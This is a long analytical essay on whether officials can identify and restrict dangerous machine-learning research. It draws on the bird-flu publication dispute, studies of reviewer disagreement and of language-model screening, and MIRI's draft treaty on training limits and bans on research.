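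In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to let Kawaoka publish in full and by 12 to 6 to let Fouchier do the same. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets which caught the virus through the air had not died from it. Members had also heard more about how the mutations could help health workers spot dangerous strains in birds, and nobody had found a workable way to give the missing details only to the researchers who needed them. One of the six who voted against publication, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been one-sided.

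The list of effects had worked as intended, since both papers plainly described an agent and an effect on it. The experts disagreed about how dangerous the virus was, how useful the details were and whether secrecy was practical, none of which could be settled with a list. The reversal also shows that expert judgement can change within four months, so an official should record the reasons for a decision as well as the result.

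Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that researchers can adjust how they describe the benefits of their work. The scientists who reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005 first described their motive as "historical curiosity". Late in the revision of their paper, they added a statement that its fundamental purpose was to protect public health. The statement may have been sincere, but a reviewer should look beyond the paper's introduction for evidence of a benefit.

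American policy has changed several times since then. From 2014 to 2017 the government stopped funding certain experiments that could make flu and some coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy that covered many more agents and was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to replace it within 120 days. Under the order, agencies also had to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the replacement was ready, and end funding for such work in countries such as China and Iran.

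The order defines this research by seven outcomes that closely follow those listed in 2007, but it applies them to any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society. Dropping the fixed list of agents makes the rule harder to evade but leaves more to the reviewer's judgement.

### How machine learning compares

Three features make dangerous research easier to control. Officials can find it more easily if it has recognisable marks, such as the name of a virus. Withholding it is more effective if rivals cannot easily replace it with other knowledge. And if using it takes scarce materials, officials can control those materials even after the knowledge spreads.

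| Field | Recognisable marks | Replaceable by other knowledge | Scarce materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Strong: particular materials, measurements and designs | Partly: rivals can repeat the work, but slowly | Yes: enriched uranium or plutonium |
| Cryptography | Fairly strong: an attack has a known target | Often: others find the same mathematics | Few, though some attacks need a lot of computing power |
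| Biology | Fairly strong: named agents and effects | Often: different changes can have the same effect | Some: virus samples, custom DNA and suitable laboratories |
| Machine learning | Weak for general methods, stronger for attacks on safeguards | Usually: many methods do similar jobs | Only for training large models |

These ratings are rough, and cases within each field vary a lot. Nuclear weapons have the combination of ratings most favourable to secrecy, yet the Soviet Union had a bomb four years after the United States did. An official should not expect secrecy to work better in a field that is harder to control in every respect.

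Dangerous research is hardest to recognise in machine learning. The 2017 paper on learning from human preferences was about simulated robots and Atari games, so no official searching for risks from chatbots would have picked it out. A few papers are easier to spot because they describe an attack on a particular safeguard.

Other researchers can also often find a substitute for a withheld machine-learning result. Different methods can produce similar results, as diffusion and ordinary language models do, and several companies often work on the same problem. Researchers also change employers and take what they know with them. Withholding a paper may delay others, but they seldom all need a single number, like Fermi's measurement of carbon.

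Whether restricting materials would work for machine learning depends on what somebody wants to do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis contrast nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and a large government effort, with language models, which they say individuals and small organisations can reproduce. Their main example is Alpaca, a cheap model from Stanford, but its makers avoided most of the expense by starting with weights that Meta had already trained. Training a leading model from scratch still takes thousands of advanced chips, which governments can track and restrict to some extent. Adjusting a model that is already public can cost as little as a dollar in computing time, and controls on chips will not prevent it.

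### Copying the biology list for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose using biology's seven effects to judge research on language models, and they offer an AI version of each. Some translate fairly well, such as the comparison between defeating a vaccine and producing text that existing content checks cannot catch. Others change their meaning completely. The counterpart of letting a virus infect new species is making language models cheaper to use, which lets more people misuse them. The counterpart of making a population more vulnerable to a disease is society's growing dependence on AI, which no single experiment produces.

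These broad versions would flag far too many papers. A paper on making training 5% cheaper would qualify under the item on cost, as would most papers on faster chips or smaller models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis themselves conclude that research on language models and other generative AI counts as research of concern. An official choosing a few papers from thousands needs a list that excludes most of them. In the bird-flu case, researchers could observe the effect by checking whether ferrets in separate cages caught the virus.

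The proposal also lacks the main means of enforcing the biology rules. Universities follow those rules largely because they want government grants, whereas private companies pay for most of the leading work on language models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge this, and add that rules in one country may not prevent misuse in another. They also say that the biology guidelines, which asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across 14 categories of damage, had little lasting effect on what biologists did. They still favour the idea, partly for its political value in showing that governments take the risks seriously. Their practical recommendations are mostly about testing and labelling finished models, which would not help someone who has only a paper to assess.

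A much shorter list might be useful. Resistance to countermeasures is the effect that carries over best, provided that the paper names the defence and measures how often the method defeats it. An official could then read the summary and the main table of results and recognise a method that removes the safety training from a widely used model, or one that hides malicious software from virus scanners. Many researchers publish such methods because they want developers to fix the weakness, just as the flu researchers wanted health workers to recognise dangerous strains. The official would still have to ask an expert whether the defence can be repaired before attackers use the method, and whether delaying the paper would allow time for the repair.

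## How often do such judgements go wrong?

No published study appears to have measured how often officials misjudge machine-learning papers. Some of their mistakes are predictable from simple arithmetic, though, and researchers have measured similar mistakes among conference reviewers and in automated screening.

### Why most flagged papers would be harmless

Suppose researchers publish 100,000 papers in a year and 100 of them describe a dangerous method. An office gives every paper a quick first check to decide which need a closer look. This screening catches 80% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Experts then examine every flagged paper and keep the flag on 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones. All these rates are illustrative.

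| | Dangerous papers | Harmless papers | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by screening | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Still flagged after the expert check | 72 | 50 | 59% |

Screening flags 80% of dangerous papers and only 5% of harmless ones, but harmless papers are so much more common that they make up more than 98% of the 5,075 flagged papers the office is left with. For half of the flagged papers to be dangerous, screening could wrongly flag only about one harmless paper in 1,250. Experts then have to identify the dangerous papers, and checking every flagged paper at two hours each would keep about six people busy for a year.

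The final share also depends on how many dangerous papers there are, which nobody knows. If there were 10, about 7 would remain after both checks, along with 50 harmless ones, and the share would be 13%. If there were 1,000, the share would be 94%.

The calculation also assumes that the experts rarely repeat the screeners' mistakes. Their 1% error rate applies to harmless papers that the screeners have already misjudged, which are probably the hardest to clear. If an alarming title or an exaggerated summary misled the experts too, they might keep the flag on 20% of these papers. About 1,000 harmless papers would then remain, and only 7% of the flagged papers would be dangerous. If the experts made exactly the same mistakes as the screeners, that share would stay at 1.6%. The experts should therefore look at different evidence, for example by running the code or finding out what attackers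 already use.

### How often experts disagree

An expert error rate of 1% is probably optimistic. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has twice tested its reviewers by giving the same papers to two committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe the larger test, which they ran in 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They picked 10% of submissions at random, recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for them, and split those reviewers randomly between two copies of each paper. The reviewers did not know there was another copy.

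When two committees judged the same 882 papers, they disagreed about whether to accept 203 of them, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. In an earlier test, in 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

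Some of these papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed senior reviewers what the other committee had written, the reviewers called the paper borderline in 48% of responses and conceded that the other committee was right in only 7%. But in some cases one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

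Agreement was worst when the committees had to pick out a few papers from many. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers could also tick a box to request an ethics review, for concerns such as privacy, discrimination or harmful applications. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, again with only three in common. Chance alone would have produced about one shared paper or none, so the flags were not purely random, but a paper flagged by one committee had only about a one-in-seven chance of being flagged by the other.

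The two committees disagreed about the ethics flag on 39 papers. Assuming there was a right answer for each paper, one committee was wrong each time, so at least 39 of their 1,764 decisions (2.2%) were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since both committees may have overlooked the same problems.

The experiments included no lay reviewers, and the committees were mostly judging quality, so officials assessing danger may disagree at different rates. Two officials looking up how many chips a training run used should agree more often than two professors deciding whether an idea is interesting. They would probably disagree more about whether a method could become part of a harmful system, because that takes judgement.

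The results suggest that one expert's opinion should not settle a difficult case. Even a panel can change its mind, as the American biosecurity board did within four months over bird flu. An office could ask two experts separately and record where they differ. Their agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be consistent but still wrong if they accepted papers according to their number of references.

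### Screening biology preprints with a language model

The closest thing to a trial of screening for dangerous research comes from biology. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) started with 52,713 papers posted on the website bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025, before peer review. A simple program searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous viruses, bacteria and chemicals, and for related technical terms. It kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5%.

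The researchers then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model from 2025. It scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, nine of which came from American dual-use categories much like the seven effects listed in 2007. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. The researchers flagged any paper that averaged 3 or more on a criterion. They flagged 11.4% of the papers on at least one of the nine dual-use criteria, and 23.2% on at least one of the 17.

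To check the method, Sharma and colleagues also scored 500 biology papers that the word search had rejected and 500 papers from a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The biology papers averaged 0.02 across all criteria and the papers from the site averaged 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the papers that the word search had kept. The model could therefore separate research on dangerous diseases from unrelated work, but an official needs to separate dangerous virus papers from harmless ones, which is much harder.

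The repeated scores agreed only moderately. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no better than chance, agreement ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80 across the 17 criteria. Eight criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. An open-weight model gave the selected papers an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's average, so the number of flags may depend heavily on which model an office uses.

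Sharma and colleagues did not compare the flags with experts' judgements, and they say that a flagged paper is not necessarily dangerous. One flagged paper examined how a bat virus related to the one behind COVID-19 enters human cells and evades immune defences, which public-health researchers have good reason to study. The 11.4% therefore measures how much work the system would send to experts. Nobody knows how many of the flagged papers the experts would clear, or how many dangerous ones the word search discarded.

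An office could not easily copy this system for machine learning, because general learning methods lack the telltale names that let the word search cut the number of documents to review by 95%.

### The Transformer in 2017

In June 2017 *Attention Is All You Need*, by a group made up mostly of Google researchers, introduced the Transformer, a design that lets a model relate every word in a text directly to every other word. Earlier designs mostly read the words in order, so the Transformer made it much easier to split training across many chips. The researchers presented it mainly as a better way to translate English into German and French, and also tested it on analysing sentence structure. GPT-2 used the design two years later, and most leading language models since then have used it too.

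A reviewer at the time could have answered two of the three questions immediately. The method ran on real computers, and it obviously worked on language. The largest version took eight chips three and a half days to train. On the remaining question, the reviewer might have noted that better translation would help foreign fraudsters a little, but that they could already use free translation websites. The sensible verdict would have been "general improvement, small marginal contribution", and the office would have filed the paper without restricting it.

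That verdict looks inadequate now, but it is hard to say what a better one would have been. Anyone who flagged the Transformer because it needed little computing power and worked on language would have had to flag many other translation papers from the same year. Knowing the outcome makes the clues in this paper seem more obvious than they were. A fair test would hide the titles and dates, mix the Transformer paper with similar ones that had little influence, and ask reviewers to identify the influential one.

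Experts may also struggle to predict which papers will be influential. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between the review scores of the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 and their citation counts seven years later. Among rejected papers, lower scores did go with fewer citations, so reviewers were better at recognising weak papers. Citations measure influence, not danger, but an official who wants to identify the next paper as important as the one that introduced the Transformer also has to predict influence.

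Clearing the paper may not have been a mistake. The design is used in hacking tools, but also in medical software, translation services and much else. Whether the paper counts as dangerous depends on how someone weighs those uses and on whether another laboratory would soon have found something similar.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The dangers of GPT-2 were easy to imagine. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse, according to Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). After first releasing a small version, OpenAI released a larger one in May 2019 and offered the two largest to selected partners who were working on defences. Some people welcomed the caution, while others suggested that OpenAI rename itself "ClosedAI" or accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

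A reviewer asking the three questions would have flagged the full model, because it could run on ordinary hardware, wrote fluent English and could plausibly write propaganda. But a careful reviewer would have found little evidence on whether propagandists were short of text. Keeping the model restricted also came to depend on the goodwill of outsiders, since anyone who rebuilt it could release it. One person who did rebuild it decided not to release it, according to Crootof, to encourage better habits in the field.

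When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This doesn't prove that the original decision to withhold it was a false alarm, because the delay may have prevented some misuse, and people who spread propaganda try to hide it. Even if the model turned out to be harmless, releasing it may not have been safe given the information available in February 2019. A decision with a 10% chance of preventing serious harm would look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

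Crootof notes that such decisions are difficult because a laboratory that waits can still publish later, whereas publication cannot be undone. But she warns that following this reasoning strictly would stop useful research, because nobody can rule out every future misuse. GPT-2's staged release was a compromise that made honest users wait up to nine months.

A reviewer can guard against hindsight by writing down a prediction when making the decision, such as "within a year, investigators will find at least one campaign using this model", and giving it a rough probability. One prediction proves little, but an office with a few hundred could check whether the predicted events happened about as often as it expected. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed keeping a record of papers rejected because of their risks, including each paper's subfield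 and its authors' institutions. This record would be more useful if it also covered papers that reviewers had cleared.

### Too few people to check

An office also needs enough staff to follow its own procedures. According to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors' China ties* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general found that two overseers were not enough to vet more than 27,000 academic research awards. If two people spent a full working year on nothing else, they would have less than eight minutes for each award. The criticism comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), which is partly classified.

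These officials were looking for undisclosed foreign ties, not dangerous methods. Much of their work was checking forms, which should be easier than judging a paper, but the forms were often missing. About 80% of the Air Force funding transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that could have revealed a problem.

When C4ISRNET asked about hiring more people, a Pentagon official pointed to a plan for automation. In January, the Department of War had announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* that it would develop automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable". Later that year, the department ordered 30 universities and other academic institutions to audit their foreign collaborations and report by August 31, which moved part of the work onto the institutions under suspicion.

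Automated vetting has already produced errors. A congressional committee used AI tools for part of a report on military-funded research with Chinese partners. The report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when it had supported only one, and treated a paper that merely cited American military-funded work as if the military had funded the paper itself. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told C4ISRNET that investigators had made the same kinds of mistakes, such as treating co-authorship as direct collaboration, in the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign under the first Trump administration. About 30% of the initiative's 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese ties, and a jury convicted only one professor.

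Smith represents universities, which have an interest in lighter vetting, but his point applies to any system with two checks. Software that learns from the same records as the investigators may repeat their mistakes, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that they are right. David Cattler, who ran the Pentagon's security-clearance agency until last September, is more positive about automation, but he too wants it to support human analysts who can judge context and intent.

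### Can language models do the first reading?

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. AAAI, another large AI conference, used a language-model system to review all 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. At that price, an office could screen the 100,000 papers in the earlier example for less than $100,000.

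Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews made more technical errors of their own and overemphasized minor points. To test the system more directly, Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert flaws into 783 copies of published papers. The system caught 64% of the flaws, including 76% of those that made the science incorrect but only 45% of those that misrepresented the work's significance. Deciding how much a method would help an attacker is probably closer to judging significance than to finding an error in an equation.

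Performance varies a lot between systems. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older open-weight models, which found 12% of 145 planted errors. Telling them to check the paper for internal consistency raised this to 22%. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

Language models can also be too generous or too severe. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 gave 50 conference papers an average score of 6.8, against 4.3 from human reviewers, although it ranked them in a moderately similar order. It raised 46% of the concerns that the researchers classed as essential in the human reviews. *What Makes a Good AI Review?* (Jin, 2026) found the opposite problem in a pilot study of 48 papers on AI safety. Most of the systems treated between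 25% and 55% of their concerns about accepted papers as reasons to reject them, while the human decision-makers had treated none of the human reviewers' concerns that way. An office using similar software to look for danger could easily get too many false alarms or too few warnings, depending on the model and its instructions.

Writing style can also affect how a paper is judged. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had a language model rewrite 504 papers in more confident and more cautious wording while trying to keep the science the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version and rejected the cautious one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 3%. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 6% and 1%. Much of the effect seems to come from marking down cautious wording, since all three models in a follow-up test gave lower scores when phrases such as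 "appears to" were added. Sonnet showed this bias even though its scores on ordinary papers matched human reviewers' scores better than the other models' did.

That study did not test how the models judge danger. If the same bias applies, a researcher who describes a powerful attack modestly might get less attention than one who boasts about a weak attack. Someone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could understate their results.

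Models do better when the question is specific. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared specialists' and language models' answers to structured questions about 24 papers on a possible link between a virus and breast cancer. GPT-5's answers agreed with the specialists' about as closely as the specialists' agreed with one another. This is a small study in a different field, but it suggests that officials can use a model to find the number of chips, the length of the training run and any experiments on text, and to quote the sentence where each fact appears. A non-specialist can then check each quotation in seconds.

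All of these studies used models that companies have since replaced with stronger ones, so current systems probably miss fewer errors. Before relying on a model, an office should still test that model on papers that experts have already judged.

### Does screening need to be accurate?

People who favour simple questions can reply that the questions only decide which papers get a closer look, so they don't have to be accurate on their own. Doctors use imperfect screening tests for the same reason. This is a good defence against the complaint about false positives, because the expert check in the opening example removed 99% of them, and a harmless paper need be delayed only briefly.

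Experts never see the dangerous papers that screening misses, so however good they are, they can catch at most the 80 that screening sends them. An office can make screening more sensitive, but this gives the experts far more to read. If screening caught 95% of dangerous papers and wrongly flagged 20% of harmless ones, the experts would have to read about 20,000 papers, four times as many as before. The two checks together would catch about 86 dangerous papers instead of 72, which works out to about 1,100 more expert reviews for each additional dangerous paper caught. That might be worthwhile for a method that could help start a pandemic, but not for one that makes spam slightly more convincing.

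Screening also depends on experts actually reading the papers it flags. If an office has money for 500 expert reviews and screening flags 5,075 papers, it has to choose which tenth to read. The others either go through unexamined or wait indefinitely, which for a researcher hoping to publish is much like a ban. Officials under pressure may also start treating a flag as evidence of danger. An office should therefore limit the number of flags to what its experts can read, and automatically clear any paper they don't reach by a deadline. This will let some dangerous papers through, but the office will know it is taking that risk.

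It is hard to check whether screening works. The office in the example clears about 95,000 papers, including 20 dangerous ones. If it asked experts to reread a random 1,000, they would most likely find no dangerous papers, and the office might wrongly conclude that it was missing nothing. A better test is to slip in papers that experts have already judged dangerous, as Biswas and colleagues did with flawed papers, and count how many the screeners flag. These should include some whose danger is not obvious from the title, since a test of famous cases would mostly measure whether the screeners had heard of them.

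## Can these questions be written into a rule on AI research?

An office that only picks out papers for a closer look can work with vague questions, because its experts can correct many of the mistakes. A law that bans research has to be more exact, because researchers need to know in advance whether a project is legal, and a judge needs a way to check an official's decision.

The fullest draft of such a rule is the model treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty, is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds such a system with present methods. Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the will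 to sign such a treaty today, but they want a text ready in case that changes.

### What the model treaty would restrict

The United States and China would run the treaty through a council, and other countries would join later. A technical body would do the daily work, and either the United States or China could veto its decisions. The simplest provisions limit the size of training runs. The costs here are based on the same chips and rental price as the earlier examples.

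| Training run | Approximate cost | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Up to $21,000 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | $21,000 to $2.1 million | Approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | More than $2.1 million | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | More than $210,000 | Ban |

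Anyone could keep up to 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Running efficiently, these would reach the lower limit in about a week and the upper one in two years. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

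An official could apply these limits with the formula for training costs, without judging anybody's ideas. But the limits become weaker as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps halving about every eight months, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take less than 2 × 10^22 in four years, and 16 chips could train it in about 11 days.

The treaty therefore restricts methods too. In training runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would read the training code to check. Officials would not have to prove that a new method is dangerous, because it would be banned from these larger runs until the technical body added it to the list. A non-specialist could look up a method's name on the list, but recognising an unlisted method in somebody else's code takes skill.

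The list does not cover small experiments, where many new methods begin. Article VIII is meant to close that gap by restricting research itself. It covers better ways of training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase model capabilities" in the direction of superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the computation needed to build it. It also covers better AI chips and ways to spread training across many small sites. The last item matters because, according to one conference paper described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer with less than $4 billion of hardware could pass 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in current regulation, using clusters too small to trigger monitoring.

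Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities. The technical body could even approve training runs above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving cars. The body would sort restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would have to monitor, and a banned one, which nobody could fund, teach or publish.

The article does not specify how large an improvement must be to count as significant or dramatic. According to the notes that follow it, however, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. A paper that makes training 5% cheaper would probably be legal under the article but not under the notes.

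Research Controls, a division of the technical body, would settle such cases. It would have a representative from each member country and answer researchers' questions, and it could change the definitions, subject to the veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately for 30 days, so a legal project could be banned overnight. In effect, the treaty leaves the hardest question, which research to ban, unanswered and has a committee decide it. That is understandable, since any fixed list would soon be out of date.

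### How governments would check

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), a June workshop paper, examines how governments could tell whether others were obeying such restrictions, but leaves open which research to restrict. It lists 28 measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants and permanent auditors inside AI companies. Two resemble the screening of papers. The organisations most able to do banned research would have to register their plans before starting and submit their results before publishing.

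Registration would mainly stop people from breaking the rules by accident. It would also make deliberate violations easier to prove, because researchers who skipped it could hardly claim to have misunderstood the boundary. Scher admits that predicting the effects of research is inherently difficult. He suggests using software to speed up the reviews and to check companies' code without revealing their secrets to inspectors. That software would need a definition of banned research, which the treaty lacks.

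Small experiments are the biggest gap. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or roughly 10^21 FLOP in total. That much computing would cost about $2,100 at the earlier price. He knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to find out which are worth using. Scher therefore places more hope in checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods. It would probably be easier for a government to prevent large-scale use of a banned idea than to prevent people from coming up with it.

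### Three simpler tests

Soon after the treaty appeared, an online reader suggested several simpler definitions of banned research, calling them bad ideas meant to prompt better ones. Two examples show how these definitions would work: a self-driving system whose network learns from video to steer and brake, and a new way of adjusting weights that halves the computation needed to train any network.

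One test would require researchers to declare a specific task, such as driving, and would reject anything as broad as predicting text. The driving system would pass. The new training method would fail if its inventors described it honestly, because they designed it to train anything. But they could pass by trying it only on the driving network and declaring driving as their task. Researchers could also pass without meaning to mislead, as the Transformer's inventors might have done by declaring translation. A non-specialist can apply this test in a minute, but it mostly catches researchers who advertise how general their method is.

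Another test would make a system illegal if other researchers could copy it into a different field and it worked well there. This would cover the new training method, whatever field its inventors first showed it in. The result for the driving system depends on what people copy. A finished driving network is useless for writing essays, but with some retraining it might steer a delivery robot, and the procedure that trained it might work on text. The rule would have to specify whether it covers the weights, the code or the procedure, and how different the two fields must be. Even then it would ban harmless tools, since standard statistical methods work in almost every field. Somebody would also have to run the experiment, and a failed attempt proves little, as the research on tree search showed. An official assessing a new paper would usually have no experimental result to use.

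The remaining test would ban a system if testers could make it do anything on a list of harmful things. Testers might make the car follow a particular person or drive into a crowd. If the list covered only cyberattacks and weapon design, the car would pass. If it included carrying a load to a chosen address with nobody on board, which would be useful to a bomber, the rule would ban the car for something it is built to do. Testers couldn't test the new training method until somebody trained a model with it. A small model trained for the paper would probably be harmless, so the method would pass, and a company could then use it to train a model a thousand times larger. This test suits finished systems, and the American framework for "covered frontier models" already relies on a similar one.

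The reader also suggested that researchers could remove the specialised knowledge from their system and show that the system no longer worked. That would be real evidence, but a network that learns everything from video may have no separate knowledge to remove. Another suggestion was to ask why the project is promising and accept only reasons specific to its field. Researchers could easily satisfy this with careful wording, as the late change to the 1918 flu paper suggests.

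Of these, the copying test comes closest to separating the two examples. A better version might restrict a method only if it works in several fields and brings a large gain on an agreed measure, such as halving the cost of training. Experts would still have to test the method in training runs of several sizes, because evidence Scher cites suggests that some of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large runs.

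One of the treaty's authors replied to the reader that they had no good answers yet about the details of Article VIII, and that this might be the author's next big project. They already knew the problem was hard. In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) had named telling benign AI from dangerous AI as a particular challenge in checking compliance. The workshop paper then set the definition aside, and MIRI's publication list, which runs to September 2026, shows no later paper devoted to it.

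Bans of this kind seem to have received little attention before the treaty. An earlier online post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, concerns artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across mental tasks. The writer reports asking between five and ten people the question in the title. All of them, including some who knew about policy, said they had not thought about it. The writer attributes this mostly to the lack of political support for a ban. As an example of the problems a ban would face, the writer cites the difficulty of defining AGI, or of defining what counts as an attempt to write one.

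### Ratings and schedules

A rule could also rate a paper on several features instead of setting a single cutoff. In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Tübingen rates knowledge as low or high on five criteria: the size and nearness of the harm, ease of access, the skill needed, and how aware people are of the knowledge or its misuse. An official who writes down these ratings leaves a record that others can challenge.

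The table has problems as a legal test, though. It gives no weights and no score at which a paper becomes too dangerous. Two of the scales also run in the opposite direction from the others, because a "high" rating for access or skill means that the knowledge is hard to get, which is reassuring. An official who counted the highs would therefore find a method more worrying when fewer people could use it. The table also suits the driving system better than the new training method, whose possible harm ranges from nothing to damage to whole societies, depending on who uses it and for what.

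Hagendorff also describes eight grades of availability, from a bare idea to a ready-made product. This scale may be more useful to a lawmaker, because a rule could allow the paper to be published and restrict only the release of weights or a finished tool.

*Restricting dangerous research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests an AI version of the Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules. In the convention, Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons, Schedule 2 for those with small-scale peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 for those with large-scale ones. The essay suggests putting autonomous lethal weapons in the AI version's Schedule 1, AI agents in Schedule 2 and personalised advertising in Schedule 3.

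Schedules are easy for a non-specialist to use, and they allow light rules for most of the field. But people now use agents for so much ordinary work that they would move to Schedule 3 under the convention's logic, however dangerous some of them are. A self-driving car would presumably go there too. The new training method has no obvious place, because the schedules would list applications and the method could improve all of them. An inspector can also test for a chemical's fixed formula, whereas a programmer can write the same method in many ways.

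### Why vague criteria are weak in American law

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about an encryption algorithm he had written, along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him the code was a munition, so he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that the First Amendment protects source code as speech.

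Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, explain the limits of this ruling. An appeals court later declined to treat object code, which only machines read, as protected speech. Another appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected but that judges should also consider what the code does. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, because people write and discuss them, but probably not model weights, which resemble object code. If they are right, the law gives the most protection to the paper that a reviewer has to assess and the least to the weights, which help an unskilled attacker most.

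Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, a legal order or rule that stops speech before it is published. Courts presume that such restraints are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show that publication "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. In 1971 it could not show this about the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and newspapers printed them.

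The government did better in 1979, when a district judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The ban ended when a newspaper published a letter on the subject and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on the judge's decision.

A reviewer who finds that a method could become part of a harmful system has not shown that publishing it will surely cause damage. Other people would still have to collect data, train a model and decide to misuse it. Someone would also have to build a hydrogen bomb before it could hurt anyone, but the government could point to what the finished weapon does. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. This autumn's cyberattacks did real harm, but nobody can trace them to a single paper.

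Requiring a licence to release a model would be easier to defend. According to Mark and Scher, a licensing scheme that restricts speech generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. "Could it become part of a harmful system?" is too vague a standard, because an official could use it to refuse almost anything. An official who cannot check the mathematics would also need an expert to defend the refusal. The researcher's lawyer could easily find another expert who disagreed, given how often conference committees reach opposite decisions on the same paper.

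Courts do allow the government some restrictions. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a charity from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, and the Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think similar reasoning could support limits on releasing dangerous models. Judges have also upheld several rules aimed at what software does, and one judge allowed a prosecution for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions.

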